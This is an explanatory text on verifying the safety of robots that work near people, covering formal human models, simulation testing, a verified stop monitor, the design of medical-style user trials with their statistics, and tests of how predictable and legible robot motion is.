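In factories, engineers mainly worry about the next few seconds. For a service robot in a hospital, the person's condition over several minutes also matters. Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues (2021), in *A Deployment Framework for Formally Verified Human-Robot Interactions*, therefore include fatigue in their model. After *t* seconds of walking, a person's fatigue is

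F(t) = 1 − e^(−νt)

where 0 means fully rested and ν (the Greek letter nu) is higher for people who tire quickly. The model treats a person as exhausted when F reaches 0.99. For someone "young and sick", this takes just under eight minutes of walking, for someone "elderly and healthy" almost ten, and for someone "young and healthy" more than two and a half hours. The modelled person may also ignore an instruction or start and stop walking unprompted.

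The researchers applied the framework to a robot in a hospital corridor. It leads one person to an item and then follows a doctor who needs it to carry some tools. The mission fails if the battery runs out or either person becomes exhausted. Using statistical model checking with 389 runs per set-up, the team predicted how likely the robot was to finish in time. They then ran each set-up about 100 times with real users controlling the people:

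| Set-up | Time limit | Predicted success | Observed success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two young, healthy people, battery at 30% | 70 s | 90–100% | 96.1% |
| The same people, battery at 90% | 70 s | 90–100% | 94.5% |
| One elderly, healthy person and one young, sick person | 80 s | 90–100% | 100% |

All three results fall within the predicted range, but this was an easier test than "deployment" suggests. Users steered figures in a simulator from a keyboard, with no physical robot, and the simulator calculated the figures' fatigue from benchmark data instead of measuring anyone's. The agreement is good evidence that the team correctly translated the model into working software, which the experiment was mainly meant to test, but it provides little evidence about whether real patients tire this way.

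The researchers caused two failures on purpose. In one, the doctor started walking about 270 seconds after the robot had served the first person, and the robot ran out of battery. Charging it to 90% before the mission was enough to handle such a delay. In the other, the sick person wandered off the planned route and kept walking to the point of exhaustion. The model could not represent someone straying from the route, so the high predicted success rate did not account for this. Fixing that required revising the model rather than changing a setting.

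*Analyzing the impact of human errors on interactive service robotic scenarios* (Lestingi et al., 2024) extended the framework with several kinds of error. In one scenario, a robot has 700 seconds to bring a patient to a waiting room, help a doctor fetch tools and then take the patient to be treated. It succeeds about 80% of the time with ordinary error rates. The success rate falls to about 55% with an inattentive patient and to about 25% with a patient at high risk of a sudden collapse.

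The doctor's inexperience with robots made no difference in this scenario. An inexperienced doctor typically returns to her normal pace too soon after a warning that she is too close to the robot. But she walks at 1.4 metres per second and the robot moves at no more than 0.26, so she seldom gets a warning. In another scenario, where the doctor and robot work close together on the same task, inexperience reduced the success rate by more than 70%. A hospital could therefore focus its training on the staff who work closest to the robot.

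The researchers lacked data on error rates and chose them arbitrarily, so the percentages are not forecasts. Even the order of the risks depends on how much they raised each rate. "Success" also requires the robot to complete its mission in time, so a patient's late arrival counts as a failure, just as a collapse does. A safety team would have to count these outcomes separately.

### A worker who weighs up her options

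Some models also represent why people choose one action over another. In a *noisy-preference* model, a person usually picks the option she likes best but sometimes picks another. The probability that she picks an option is proportional to e^(β × value), where value is how much she likes the option and β measures how consistently she follows her preferences.

Suppose a worker can get a part by reaching across the arm's path or by walking round, which takes six seconds longer. If she cares only about time and β is 0.5 per second, she walks round with probability 1 / (1 + e^3), or about 5%. Moving the parts rack so that the detour takes only two extra seconds raises this to 27%. A designer can therefore use the model to help compare layouts, which a list of slips can't do.

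The results are sensitive to β, however. With a value of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the worker takes the six-second detour 35% of the time. Including the danger is a more serious problem. If the engineer counts an injury as a loss of 1,000 seconds and assumes that reaching across will cause one, the formula gives reaching across a probability of almost zero. But a worker who thinks the arm is switched off doesn't expect an injury. The engineer has to calculate the values from what the worker believes, or the model will exclude the accidents that mode confusion causes. A proof based on this model holds only for people with the assumed beliefs and preferences.

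Psychologists have built still more detailed models of memory and reasoning, including SOAR and ACT-R. Askarpour considers them useful for representing errors such as trusting a system too much, but they are so large that engineers have to simplify them heavily before a model checker can use them. SOAR also performs only one operation at a time, so it can't easily represent someone who signals to a robot while walking towards it.

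### Testing the robot's software with a simulated person

All these proofs can miss a mistake in the robot's actual software. Simulations can test that software by running it with a simulated worker. In 2015, Araiza-Illan, Western, Pipe and Eder proposed organising such tests through *coverage-driven verification*, a method from chip design.

A test generator sets what will happen in each run, such as when the worker enters the cell and whether she looks at the robot. The simulated worker carries out these actions while the robot's software responds. Automatic checkers compare the robot's behaviour with the requirements throughout the run. A coverage count records which situations, requirements and parts of the code the tests have exercised, so the team knows what to test next.

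For example, a worker might enter a cell from any of three sides, at one of three speeds, during any of four phases of the arm's movement, with or without a load. That makes 72 combinations. If the generator picks them at random, 72 runs cover only about 63% of them on average, and covering them all takes about 350 runs on average. A generator that uses the coverage count to choose the missing combinations needs 72 runs.

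The count should include how often each checker had something to check, because a run in which nobody enters the cell is no evidence that the arm stops in time. A model checker can help fill such gaps. If it finds a path to a rarely visited state in the simplified model, the team can turn that path into a script for the simulated worker and run it with the real software.

Even full coverage leaves a lot untested. Each of the 72 combinations can occur with many different timings and postures, and each run tries only one variation. The combinations also cover only situations that someone thought to list. For example, the tests will not include a worker who backs into the cell while talking to a colleague unless the team has given the simulated worker that behaviour.

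### Searching for the most dangerous behaviour

Dangerous accidents often require several unusual actions in a particular order, which random tests rarely produce. If a worker can take any of six actions at each of eight steps, there are about 1.7 million possible sequences. At ten seconds per simulation, simulating them all one after another would take 194 days.

A search can use a danger score to choose which sequences to try. The score might depend on how close the arm came to the worker and how fast it was moving. The software tries some sequences, keeps the most dangerous ones and varies them further. A sequence in which the arm missed her head by ten centimetres is still a promising starting point.

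Huck, Ledermann and Kröger applied this idea to factory workers. They left out sequences of actions that the workflow makes impossible and prioritised behaviour close to the normal routine. A safety team will take failures found this way more seriously, since a worker is more likely to skip one step than to make five bizarre moves in a row. Fontaine and Nikolaidis looked for many different failures instead of the single worst one. They studied robot arms that guess which object a user wants, and varied both the user's commands and the positions of the objects. Designers learn more from a varied set of failures than from many versions of the same one.

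A search can also measure how far normal behaviour is from causing a failure. The doctor in the hospital corridor caused one by waiting 270 seconds. An engineer could halve the delay and run the simulation again, then keep halving the interval between the longest delay that works and the shortest that fails. Six runs would locate the limit to within about five seconds, assuming that a longer delay never helps and everything else stays the same. If the limit were 20 seconds, an ordinary conversation could stop the robot, but if it were 250 seconds, the hospital might reasonably accept the risk.

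When a search finds a collision, engineers can replay it, find the cause and check whether a repair works. They still have to judge whether a real person would behave that way and whether the collision depends on a flaw in the simulator. A search that finds no collision is harder to interpret. After 10,000 random runs without a failure, engineers can calculate an upper limit on the failure rate for that simulated population. They can't do this for 10,000 runs of a search, because the software chose those runs by how dangerous they were rather than by how often people behave that way.

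### Proving a small monitor instead of the robot

Proofs become much harder when a neural network controls the robot. A team can leave the network unverified and instead verify a small program that monitors the robot and can stop it, like the program described earlier that sits between the learned controller and the motors.

Rashid (2026), in *LeanSafeHRC*, presents a monitor of this kind, written in Lean 4. Lean is both a programming language and a proof checker, so the theorems are about the same code that makes the decisions. The monitor receives the distance between person and robot, the robot's speed and the contact force, along with whether a person is present and whether there is an emergency signal. It compares the measurements with thresholds set by the user and assigns one of four risk levels, each of which leads to one action:

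| Risk level | Condition | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | None of the conditions below | Continue |
| Warning | Person within the warning distance, or robot too fast | Reduce speed |
| Danger | Person within the stopping distance, or too much force | Protective stop |
| Emergency | Emergency signal | Emergency stop |

If several conditions apply, the most serious one determines the level.

Rashid proves three main theorems, which hold for every choice of thresholds and every set of readings. The monitor never selects an action that the safety policy forbids at the current risk level. It allows the robot to continue unrestricted only if the risk level is "safe". It always selects the mildest action that the policy permits, so it doesn't stop the robot needlessly.

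The monitor has only four levels, with one action for each, so a careful reader could check most of this by hand, and Rashid does not present the proofs as difficult. Proofs in Lean would be more useful for a larger monitor that several programmers change over the years, because Lean would reject the old proof if a change broke one of the guarantees.

The theorems don't cover the sensors or the thresholds. If a camera fails to detect someone, the monitor will follow its policy correctly and still let the robot continue, as long as the robot's speed and the other readings look normal. If an engineer enters a stopping distance of one centimetre instead of one metre, the monitor will satisfy all the theorems but stop the robot far too late.

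The case study consists of seven situations that Rashid chose to cover all four risk levels, with no physical robot or live sensor data. The monitor responded as intended in all seven. One combines a safe distance with excessive contact force, which suggests that a sensor is wrong, so a protective stop is a sensible response. But the monitor assesses each situation without using the previous one. A real installation would need hysteresis or a manual restart to keep the monitor from switching back and forth at a threshold, and either would require new proofs.

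Tests on real machines can reveal problems that the proofs leave out. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report, describes monitors for a robot arm designed to grasp space debris. The monitors detected faults that the researchers had deliberately introduced. The experiments also showed that requirements which seemed satisfactory in simulation did not always fit the limits of the physical hardware. Another example in the report, closer to factory work, checks the distance between an overhead robot and a human operator, but only in a simulated warehouse.

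A monitor like Rashid's doesn't predict what people will do, so it depends less on a model of the person than the other methods do. But the engineer needs such a model to choose the thresholds, so the result still holds only for people who behave as the model assumes. If the engineer sets the threshold using the stopping distance of 1.3 metres calculated earlier for a walking adult, the monitor would command the stop as proved, but a running child could reach the robot before it had stopped.

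## Designing user trials that count as safety evidence

A formal model or simulation predicts what happens if people behave as the modeller assumed. A team has to watch people use the robot to find out how they really behave. The robot from the hazard analysis, for example, helps patients out of a chair by raising the two handles they hold. If a hospital were going to use it, the team would want to claim that patients and nurses can use it without anyone falling.

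### Improving a design and testing a finished one

Early in development, the team might ask five people to try a prototype, say what they are thinking and suggest changes. Medical device engineers call this a *formative* evaluation. At the end, the team runs a *summative* evaluation, in which it gives the finished robot to people from the intended user groups and watches without helping.

Only the final test, called the summative evaluation, supports a safety claim. Formative results describe an earlier version of the robot, which the team has since changed. The participants may also have been unusually careful, or employees who don't like to criticise a colleague's work. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) accepts these weaknesses in a formative evaluation. In the final test, it rules out asking participants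 to think aloud and, with rare exceptions, using the manufacturer's own staff. If the team fixes a serious flaw found in the final test, it has to test the changed parts again.

The international counterpart is the standard IEC 62366-1. The International Electrotechnical Commission lists edition 1.1 as current, and the text should stay the same until its stability date of 2028 (IEC, 2020). The amendment in this edition requires manufacturers, before the test, to choose the scenarios in which a mistake could be hazardous and define correct use for each (IEC, 2020). They must also justify how they divide participants into groups, and find the root cause of any error or difficulty that could lead to a hazardous situation. According to the Johner Institute, a consultancy, the standard does not strictly require a test with users, but a manufacturer that chooses another method has to justify it.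 FDA expects a test with users when mistakes could cause serious harm, although its guidance isn't legally binding.

FDA revised its human factors guidance in August 2026, for the first time in ten years. The consultancy Research Collective reports that FDA lists three changes: new definitions, a shorter section on documentation, and the removal of an appendix on how to structure reports. The list doesn't include the advice on the number of participants. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) also describes the core expectations for the final test as unchanged. A companion document, FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2026), covers which results a manufacturer has to submit and doesn't address the design of the test.

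Makers of warehouse arms or household robots have no duty to follow these medical rules, but they can use the same procedure.

### Participants and training

FDA recommends at least 15 people from each distinct user group. Groups are distinct if they do different tasks with the device or differ in a way likely to affect how they use it. The chair robot's users are patients and nurses, so its trial needs at least 30 people, or 45 if a children's ward will use it too. The patients should also vary in ways that affect the task. The hazard analysis suggested that someone with one weak hand might never press hard enough to start the robot, so the patient group should include people like this.

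Colleagues are easier to recruit than patients. In *A Virtual Mechanical Interaction Layer Enables Resilient Human-to-Robot Object Handovers* (2025), 9 of the 16 participants had experience with robotics, and 8 of those had a lot. That may be acceptable for comparing control methods, but a patient may pull on the object when the gripper hesitates, whereas someone who knows why it hesitates will probably wait.

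Participants should get the same training as real users, which for a hospital visitor is none. Because people forget, the FDA wants a gap of an hour to several days between training and testing. For a nurse who will use the robot once a month, a test four weeks after training would be more informative than one several days after.

The handover study allowed participants a second run if they hadn't followed the instructions in the first, for example because they had moved out of the robot's workspace. But in a safety trial, the first run is the one that matters. If three patients let go of a handle when they shouldn't, the team can't just promise better training, because FDA asks for data showing that the extra training works.

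### Tasks and staged failures

A *critical task* is one that could cause serious harm if the user does it wrongly or not at all. The trial should include every critical task, even rare ones. For the chair robot, correct use might mean that the patient keeps both hands on the handles until she is standing and the robot has signalled that it is ready to walk. The number of attempts should match real use. For a public-use defibrillator, FDA recommends a single session, because further attempts would be irrelevant in an emergency.

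A well-built robot may not fail during a trial, so the team has to stage some failures, such as the handles stopping halfway. *RFM-HRI* (2026) did this with a robotic crash cart, a hospital trolley for emergency supplies. Each participant went through four kinds of failure and one error-free run in random order, within seven or eight minutes. This collects reactions quickly, but after two or three failures people expect the next one, whereas a real patient may have had fifty smooth rises before the first bad one.

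It is therefore better to stage a failure after a series of normal runs and to give most weight to each person's first failure. If the team wants to compare several failures, each one should come first for some participants. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) recruited 54 people to cover every combination of failure sequence and the robot's way of repairing trust. *Meet My Sidekick!* (2026) used a simpler precaution and began with a task that was meant to be free of the influence of robot failures.

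### Live robot, video or hidden operator

Video costs little and shows every participant the same thing. *M2HRI* (2026) used recordings for this reason and showed them to 105 people. But viewers can't intervene. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026) gives the example of a robot that first grabs a stapler instead of a water bottle. Someone in the room might stop the robot before it could correct its mistake.

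*Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (2026) points out that video also leaves out motor noise and the effect of having a machine close by. But it cites recent meta-analyses as evidence that the differences between online and in-person results can be small and depend on the context.

In *Vid2Real HRI*, Hauser, Chan and colleagues (2024) tested this directly. They showed 385 people first-person videos of a robot that needed help to get through an outside door, with four versions of its behaviour. They then repeated two of the versions with a real robot and 26 people, and the results confirmed the online findings. This supports using cheap video studies to measure opinions, such as how socially intelligent the robot seemed and whether people were willing to help it, which were the measures used here. It is weaker evidence for safety, because the same team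 did both studies and neither measure records where people put their hands. A video of the chair robot could test whether patients understand its "ready" light, but not whether they shift their weight too early.

In a *Wizard of Oz* study, a hidden person operates the robot while participants believe that it acts by itself. *RFM-HRI* used this method. It lets a team study people's reactions before the software is finished, but an operator may understand a mumbled "wait" that the software would miss. The operator's interface matters too, and *Users and Wizards in Conversations* (2026) investigated how it shapes the conversation. In a final safety trial, the robot should run its own software. An operator may trigger the staged failure, as long as the robot handles everything after that.

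### What to record and when to stop

The FDA wants observers to record errors, repeated attempts, signs of confusion and *close calls*, in which someone makes a mistake or has difficulty but recovers before any harm. Afterwards, an interviewer asks open questions about each problem. Observers are still needed because people who make several errors sometimes don't notice them and have no complaints. For a robot, the team should also record its mode, movements and contact forces on the same clock as the video. Otherwise nobody can tell, for example, whether a patient let go of the robot's handles before or after they stopped.

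Questionnaires are useful for measuring perceived safety. Dixon, in *Verifying Autonomous Robots*, describes user validation as a way to establish whether participants see robots as safe and trustworthy. These perceptions don't establish that participants are physically safe, because a patient may feel safe with her feet in the wrong place.

Many experiments discard the data that a safety team needs most. *Meet My Sidekick!* excluded 9 of its 45 participants because the robot had failed unexpectedly or they had made mistakes in the questionnaires. Excluding them makes sense in a study of how people perceive a robot's identity. In a safety trial, the team should report any unplanned failure that happens with a person present.

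The medical rules set no pass mark such as "14 out of 15". According to Emergo by UL, the 2020 amendment removed acceptance criteria from the planning of the final test and clarified that the test is meant to gather objective evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. The FDA illustrates the approach with a hypothetical infusion pump. Three participants start to flush the tube while it is still connected to the patient. In interviews, they and two participants who made no error say that the options on the screen confused them. The manufacturer redesigns the screen and tests again, and the problem is gone. With a pass mark, the manufacturer might have counted only the three errors and missed the two people who nearly made the same error.

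The team should decide beforehand when to stop a session, for example if a patient loses her balance, reports pain or asks to stop. If a physiotherapist has to catch her, the team should count that as a failed rise, even if nobody is hurt. The team also needs a rule for ending the whole trial, such as after any injury or the second time a physiotherapist has to catch a patient.

An ethics board must approve the plan, including how participants consent and how the team protects their privacy. Staged failures usually involve some deception, so researchers explain the real purpose afterwards, as *Oops, I Did It Again* did. The board won't allow a failure that could injure someone. For the chair robot, patients could wear a harness, and the handles could stop halfway but never drop. These precautions make the trial somewhat less realistic, because a patient in a harness may be bolder than she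 would be alone in her room.

### What 15 people can reveal

Suppose that one patient in ten would let go of a handle too early. The probability that none of 15 patients does so is 0.9^15, or 21%, so the trial has a 79% chance of revealing the problem. The general formula is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the share of users affected and n the number of participants:

| Share of users affected | 15 people | 30 people | 60 people |
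|---|---|---|---|
| One in 10 | 79% | 96% | 99.8% |
| One in 20 | 54% | 79% | 95% |
| One in 100 | 14% | 26% | 45% |
| One in 1,000 | 1.5% | 3% | 6% |

FDA supports its minimum of 15 participants with a study by Faulkner, who observed 60 people using a piece of software and checked how many of the known problems smaller samples would have found. Samples of 15 found 97% on average and never less than 90%. These percentages cover only the known problems. A problem that affects one user in 200 has a 74% chance of not occurring among 60 people, so it would probably not be among them. FDA calls 15 a practical minimum, concedes that the usual assumptions behind such estimates don't reflect the real world, and says that the test is not meant to measure how often errors happen.

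If a set of trials produces no failures, engineers can still calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. The 95% limit is the rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no failures. For n independent trials, it is about 3/n. With 15 people, the exact limit is 18%, so a result with no failures is still compatible with nearly one user in five making an error. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand, the team needs about 3,000 trials with no failures, or about 4,700 if it allows for one.

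Showing that serious injuries happen less than once in a thousand uses takes 3,000 trials. At five minutes each, that is 250 hours, which a large company could manage. But one in a thousand is a high rate for serious injuries, and showing that they happen less than once in a million uses would take three million trials, or 250,000 hours.

A team can also cheat by restarting its count after each failure. Even a robot that fails once in a hundred handovers will eventually complete 300 in a row without failure, after about 1,940 handovers on average. Restarting is legitimate if the team has found and fixed the cause, but the new count has to apply to the changed robot, and the report has to include the old failures.

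### Why 3,000 handovers may not be 3,000 trials

Having 30 people do 100 handovers each would be much cheaper. Suppose, though, that one person in fifty misreads the robot's signal and always pulls too early. The chance that none of the 30 is such a person is 0.98^30, or 55%. More than half of such trials would therefore produce 3,000 clean handovers, although the true failure rate is 2%, twenty times the limit the team would report.

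The formula 3/n assumes that handovers are independent, like coin tosses. But one person's handovers all depend on her eyesight, strength, habits and beliefs about the robot. Statisticians often correct for this by dividing the number of handovers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of handovers per person and ρ measures how similar one person's results are to each other. The 3,000 handovers are equivalent to about 275 independent ones if ρ is 0.1, and to 30 if ρ is 1. If no handover fails, ρ can't be estimated from the trial, because everyone's results are the same.

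A cautious team counts people rather than handovers. If none of 30 people has a failure in 100 handovers, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than one person in ten would have one in their first 100. This claim is much weaker, but the data support it if the 30 people are a fair sample of the users. The same caution applies to hidden operators. The 75 conversations in *Users and Wizards in Conversations* came from 25 users and only five operators, so they provide less information about operators than 75 conversations with different operators would.

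Repeated handovers are still worth doing, because they show how people change with practice. They just can't replace more people.

User trials are therefore good at finding misunderstandings and estimating common errors, but they can't show that rare harm is rare enough. A team can better estimate the risk of a rare accident by splitting it into steps and testing each one. Suppose that 6 of 60 patients let go of a handle too early. The true share is then probably between 4% and 20%. A test rig can release the handle 30,000 times without a patient. If the robot detects every release, its failure rate is probably below one in 10,000. Using the 20% figure for patients, both failures would occur together in at most one in 50,000 rises. This holds only if the two failures are independent, and they may not be. Patients with a weak grip might be more likely to let go, and their release might also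 be harder for the sensor to detect, so the rig should also imitate a weak grip.

### How far results carry over to daily use

These calculations don't help if the participants differ from the users. *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?* (2023) reviewed 827 studies from the main conference on human-robot interaction between 2006 and 2022. Of the 270 studies with clear information on education, 239 had highly educated participants. Of the 391 that gave an average age, about a third had an average of 24 or less. Most studies (504) didn't report how familiar participants were with computers or robots, so readers can't check whether the results would apply to beginners.

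Research for particular workplaces has the same problem. *Exploring psychophysiological methods for human-robot collaboration in construction* (2025) found that only 127 of 606 participants in the studies it reviewed, or 21%, had more than a year of construction experience. Most of the others were students. An experienced bricklayer may notice a badly balanced load sooner than a student, but may also be quicker to reach past the robot to fix it, so it isn't obvious which way the results are biased.

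Novelty can also make a short trial misleading. In *See You Later, Alligator* (2025), people took longer over a shared task when the robot arm made small talk. They spent the extra time idle, which the researchers suspect was partly due to surprise at a talking arm. After a month, workers might ignore the chatter. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) tested ways for a robot to steer people's behaviour through its own actions. These methods worked for a handful of interactions, then failed as people adapted. A robot that edges forward to get people to step aside could therefore pass a one-hour trial, but within a week people might no longer move.

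Few studies last long enough to show such changes. *RoboCafé in the Open* (2026) notes that most studies in public places look at single encounters or combine those of different people, and seldom follow the same person. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026) reports that most evaluations of navigation aids last only a few hours. In its own study, blind participants used a guiding robot in three sessions over three weeks. This is an improvement but still far from living with a robot, and very few studies of assistive robots have followed their users over time. The first months of using a home robot will therefore have to provide evidence that trials could not.

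### Who is left out

The people most likely to need a robot's help are often missing from the trials. Only 150 of the 827 studies in *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?* mentioned disability at all, and only 39 reported directly on participants' disabilities. In 12 studies, the participants were healthy or able-bodied although the aim was to develop technology for disabled people.

Thirteen studies deliberately excluded people with certain disabilities, but more often a study's design excludes them unintentionally. Many tasks required participants to watch a video, listen to a robot's voice or walk beside the robot. A blind person can't do a task that requires watching a video, but may well share a corridor with the robot later. Researchers could find such barriers by checking which abilities each step of their procedure requires.

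Some researchers run trials where the participants live. *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) recruited 18 people aged 74 to 90 from a community for independent older adults and tested the robot in an empty apartment there. Only two had any experience with autonomous robots. For testing a home robot, this group is much more suitable than people recruited through a campus noticeboard. However, people who live independently are probably fitter than many who need care, and each participant attended only one session.

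Researchers also have to change the procedure when the participants are children. *Calling for Backup* (2026) adapted an existing protocol for a classroom study, with approval from a university ethics committee. A hidden operator made the robot fail to understand a child's request to call the researcher back. Researchers can safely stage a misunderstanding like this, but they cannot ethically stage a collision with a child. At most, they can watch how close children come to a robot that is switched off or moves behind a barrier, and use this to improve the models and distances from the earlier checks.

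One group of 15 older people may not represent older users in general, because older people differ from each other more than trained warehouse workers do. If one older user in twenty has a severe tremor, a random group of 15 has a 46% chance of including nobody with one. The team should recruit such people deliberately, and should not then treat the group's error rate as the rate for all older users.

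A safety claim has to exclude any group of people the team left out of its trial. If a device doesn't suit people with certain limitations, FDA asks the manufacturer to state clearly which abilities a user needs. A nurse in a hospital can check this before fetching the robot, but in a home, a grandfather with poor eyesight may still walk into the kitchen while the robot is working, whatever the label says.

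## Testing whether people can predict the robot

A grandfather who walks into the kitchen while a robot is working can stay out of its way if he can tell where it will move next. If he knows the robot is fetching a cup from the table, it only has to be *predictable*, which means moving as he expects. If he doesn't know what it is fetching, he has to work out the goal from the movement, and *legibility* is how quickly and confidently he can do this. A movement can be predictable without being legible, just as a doctor's colleagues may expect her usual scrawl but be unable to read it.

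*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) proposes mathematical models of both properties and reports experiments that confirmed the two can conflict.

### A robot hand and two cups

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, set out the formulas in full. Both use a cost C, which is higher for less efficient paths. People expect a robot to be efficient, so the predictability of a path ξ (the Greek letter xi) is

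predictability(ξ) = e^(−C(ξ))

and the most predictable path is the one with the lowest cost. For legibility, the observer has seen the hand move from its start S to a point Q and compares the possible goals. The probability of a goal G is proportional to

P(G) × e^(−C(S→Q) − V_G(Q)) / e^(−V_G(S))

Here P(G) is how likely goal G seemed beforehand, and V_G is the lowest cost of any path from a point to G. The fraction is largest for goals that the hand can reach through Q without a detour. A path's legibility is the average probability of the true goal during the movement, weighted toward the early part.

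Suppose two cups stand 40 centimetres in front of a robot's hand, one 10 centimetres to the left and the other 10 centimetres to the right. The robot is reaching for the cup on the right. Its hand can go straight there, or move diagonally until it is in line with the cup and then go forwards. Let the cost of a path be its length divided by 2 centimetres.

| | Straight path | Bent path |
|---|---|---|
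| Total length | 41.2 cm | 44.1 cm |
| Distance to the right cup after moving 10 cm forwards | 30.9 cm | 30.0 cm |
| Distance to the left cup at that point | 32.5 cm | 36.1 cm |
| Probability of the right cup at that point | 69% | 95% |
| Predictability compared with the straight path | 1 | 0.23 |

The bent path reveals the goal much sooner, but someone who already knew the goal would be less likely to expect it.

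The 2 centimetres represent how closely the observer is paying attention. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) model distraction with a similar number. Raising the example's value from 2 to 10 centimetres lowers the probabilities to 54% and 65%, so even the bent path leaves a distracted observer unsure.

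Swinging the hand 30 centimetres to the right would raise the attentive observer's figure to 99.9%. But a real person might then doubt that the robot was going for either cup, which the formula doesn't allow for. In Dragan and Srinivasa's experiments with a simulated robot, exaggerating the path helped people at first, but beyond a certain point it brought no further benefit. In a follow-up with 90 people, those who saw the most exaggerated path were less confident halfway through than those who saw a moderate one, and more inclined to think the robot was heading for neither object. The researchers therefore limit how far a path may depart from the expected one.

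### Do people see what the formulas predict?

To test the formulas, Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to watch slowed-down videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot or a human reaching for one of two objects. Some participants drew the path they expected and then rated how well the video matched it. Others stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal. Each type of path did better on its own test, but both effects were small. The predictable paths matched expectations better than the legible ones, by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. The legible paths scored 6.75 for quick and correct guesses, compared with 5.73 for the predictable ones and 2.5 for random guessing.

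People did not find the two-armed robot's path that was designed to be predictable any more expected than the legible one. The researchers asked five more people how they thought this robot would reach for the object, and each imagined a different movement. One thought its hand would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. The formula has to measure efficiency the way people judge it, but people may not agree on what an efficient movement is for a machine they have never seen.

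In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) had 18 people prepare tea orders with a real robot. The robot fetched a coloured cup, and the participant collected the ingredients for that colour. When the cups stood close together, participants recognised the goal 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion. They didn't finish the whole order significantly faster, partly because some of them looked back at the robot to check their guess.

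Participants also tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable, apparently because it was easier to work with. In an online follow-up, 16 people imagined the movement before watching both versions, and they chose the predictable one about 70% of the time. A tester should therefore ask people what they expect before the robot moves, because afterwards they may believe they expected whatever helped them.

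Legible motion also takes longer. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) tested a robot arm that helps a user steer it and shows by its movement which object it predicts the user wants. Users put in 27% less effort, but the task took 12% longer.

### How foresight might prevent injuries

A worker who can predict the arm's movement should be able to keep clear of it, time her reach and notice sooner when something goes wrong. The evidence is best for timing, because the tea study measured when people started their part of the job.

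Some evidence also comes from corridors, where a robot's destination is obvious but people still need to know which side it will pass on. Goyal and colleagues had 45 people walk back and forth to put stickers on boards at each end of a corridor while a robot came the other way. People walked more smoothly when the robot's motion showed the passing side than when it showed the destination, especially if the robot kept updating its choice. In a second experiment, also with 45 people, legible motion helped even when people were distracted, although their ratings didn't consistently show this. Smoother walking probably means fewer awkward encounters, but it isn't a direct measure of how often people and robots collide.

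It is less certain that people will keep clear, because knowing where a robot is going can also draw them towards it. In *Visual Proactivity* (Bo, Bejarano and colleagues, 2026), 30 people walked to one of four handover points. In one version, the robot headed for a point closer to itself to suggest a change of plan. People changed their destination without being asked in 54% of the trials analysed. This version took 8.3 seconds longer on average, and people didn't rate it as more or less safe. A team that wants people to stay away from the robot has to measure how close they come.

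The idea that predicting a robot's motion helps people notice its faults is mostly an assumption. Someone who expects the hand to go to the cup on the right should quickly see that it is going left. But a legible path is a deliberate detour, so people might mistake a real fault for another detour. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), which concerns people who supervise and correct a robot, describes the effect of legible motion on their feedback as largely unexplored. An experiment on noticing faults would have to introduce a fault and time how long people take to notice it.

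### Choosing a test and a pass mark

The tester can use the task to decide when to ask people what the robot's goal is. If the robot's hand in the two-cup example moves at 0.3 metres per second, it will reach the cup about one second after it has moved 10 centimetres forwards. A worker who needs that second to pull her own hand away has to recognise the goal by the 10-centimetre point, so the tester can stop the arm there and ask which cup it was going for.

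*ReachVox* (2025) describes a study in which 18 people had to decide when a robot arm would enter the shared workspace. This task is closer to safety than naming the robot's goal, because a worker may know that she has to move her hand even if she can't name the goal.

Other measures have different weaknesses:

| Measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Naming the goal when the movement stops | A worker busy with her own task may do worse than a participant who is watching the robot |
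| Time to a correct guess | Some early guesses are lucky, so wrong ones need a penalty |
| Distance the person keeps | Fear also keeps people away, and the robot may be doing the avoiding |
| Near-contacts | They may be too rare for a small trial, and the count depends on what the team calls "near" |
| Flinching, freezing or stepping back | Some people stay calm beside an arm they can't predict |

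In one version of the tea study, the robot used an ordinary planner that only avoided collisions, and its arm moved erratically. Some participants leaned back, but most kept working while it moved. Dragan, Bauman and colleagues suggest that being in a laboratory may have made participants trust the robot too much.

Trials can also be too gentle to provoke the reactions that matter. *An analysis of the role of different levels of exchange* describes a trial with 24 people in which the robot moved at an average of 0.25 metres per second. The researchers removed sharp objects, and an observer held a stop button. These were sensible precautions, but the results don't show how people would react to the same arm at full speed with a metal part in its gripper.

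The example requirement for a corridor robot was that at least 18 of 20 visitors can tell which side it will take two seconds before it passes. If all 20 guessed left or right at random, 18 or more would be correct in only about one trial in 5,000, so a pass shows that people learn something from the robot's movement. But with 18 correct answers, as many as 28% of all visitors might still misread it (the upper 95% confidence limit).

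That pass mark is defensible if the robot also stops in time or limits the force of contact, so that a wrong guess leads only to an awkward sidestep. If correct guesses are the only protection from injury, a trial of this size is not enough. The team should also investigate every wrong answer that a participant was sure of, since an unsure person is more likely to wait.

### Lights, speech, projections and headsets

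A robot can also announce its next movement. Cohen, Bharath and colleagues showed 210 people short videos of a four-legged robot and asked them to choose what it would do next from six possible answers (*Do Robots Need Body Language?*, 2026). Without a signal, about 14% of answers were correct, roughly what random guessing would produce. Accuracy rose to 44% when the robot leaned, crouched or gestured, to 58% with lights, to 82% with speech and to 88% with text on its body.

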